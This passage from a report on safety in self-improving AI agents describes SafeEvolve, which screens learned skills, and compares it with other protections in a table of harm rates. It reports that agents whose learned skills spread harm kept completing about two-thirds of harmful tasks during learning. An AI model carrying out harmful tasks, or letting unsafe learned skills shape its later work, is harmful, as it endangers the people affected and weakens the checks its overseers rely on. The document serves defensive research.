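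Mao and colleagues developed SafeEvolve, which checks skills when the agent saves them and again when it retrieves them. One model looks for unsafe passages, and another can delete or narrow them but cannot add text. The system retires skills that repeatedly contribute to harm. A second version, SafeEvolve-UP, also tests whether a repaired skill is still useful. The researchers compared both versions with other protections on OpenClaw, averaging the results across AutoSkill and EvoSkill.

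| Protection | Harm in new sessions | Harmless tasks completed in new sessions | Harmful tasks completed during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% | 70.4% |
| Track usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% | 68.7% |
| SecureClaw | 4.7% | 60.0% | 66.9% |
| ClawKeeper | 7.3% | 59.3% | 68.9% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% | 66.0% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% | 66.2% |

SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm but also completed the fewest harmless tasks. SecureClaw, an existing tool that checks an agent's setup against fixed rules, completed many more and did about as well on safety. In new sessions, the two differed by a single harmful task out of 150. Even tracking usefulness, with no information about safety, removed more than half of the harm. But every protected agent still completed about two-thirds of the harmful tasks during learning, so these measures did much more to stop harm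 from spreading to later work than to restore refusals.

Deleting an unsafe memory may leave behind skills or rules that the agent derived from it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair these skills and rules, or on whether a problem returns when the agent starts learning again. Builders can prepare by recording which memories and tasks each new skill came from, and by repeating the safety tests after learning resumes.

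None of these studies directly compares the safety of free-form and structured self-improvement. Mao and colleagues tested SkillOpt, which limits the number of edits and gates them, but the methods they compared it with also differ in what they learn from and how they retrieve skills. Das and colleagues let each agent edit only one part of its harness and didn't test an agent that could edit every part. A direct comparison would give two copies of an agent the same tasks, feedback and number of attempts, vary only the limits on editing, and run the same safety tests on both.
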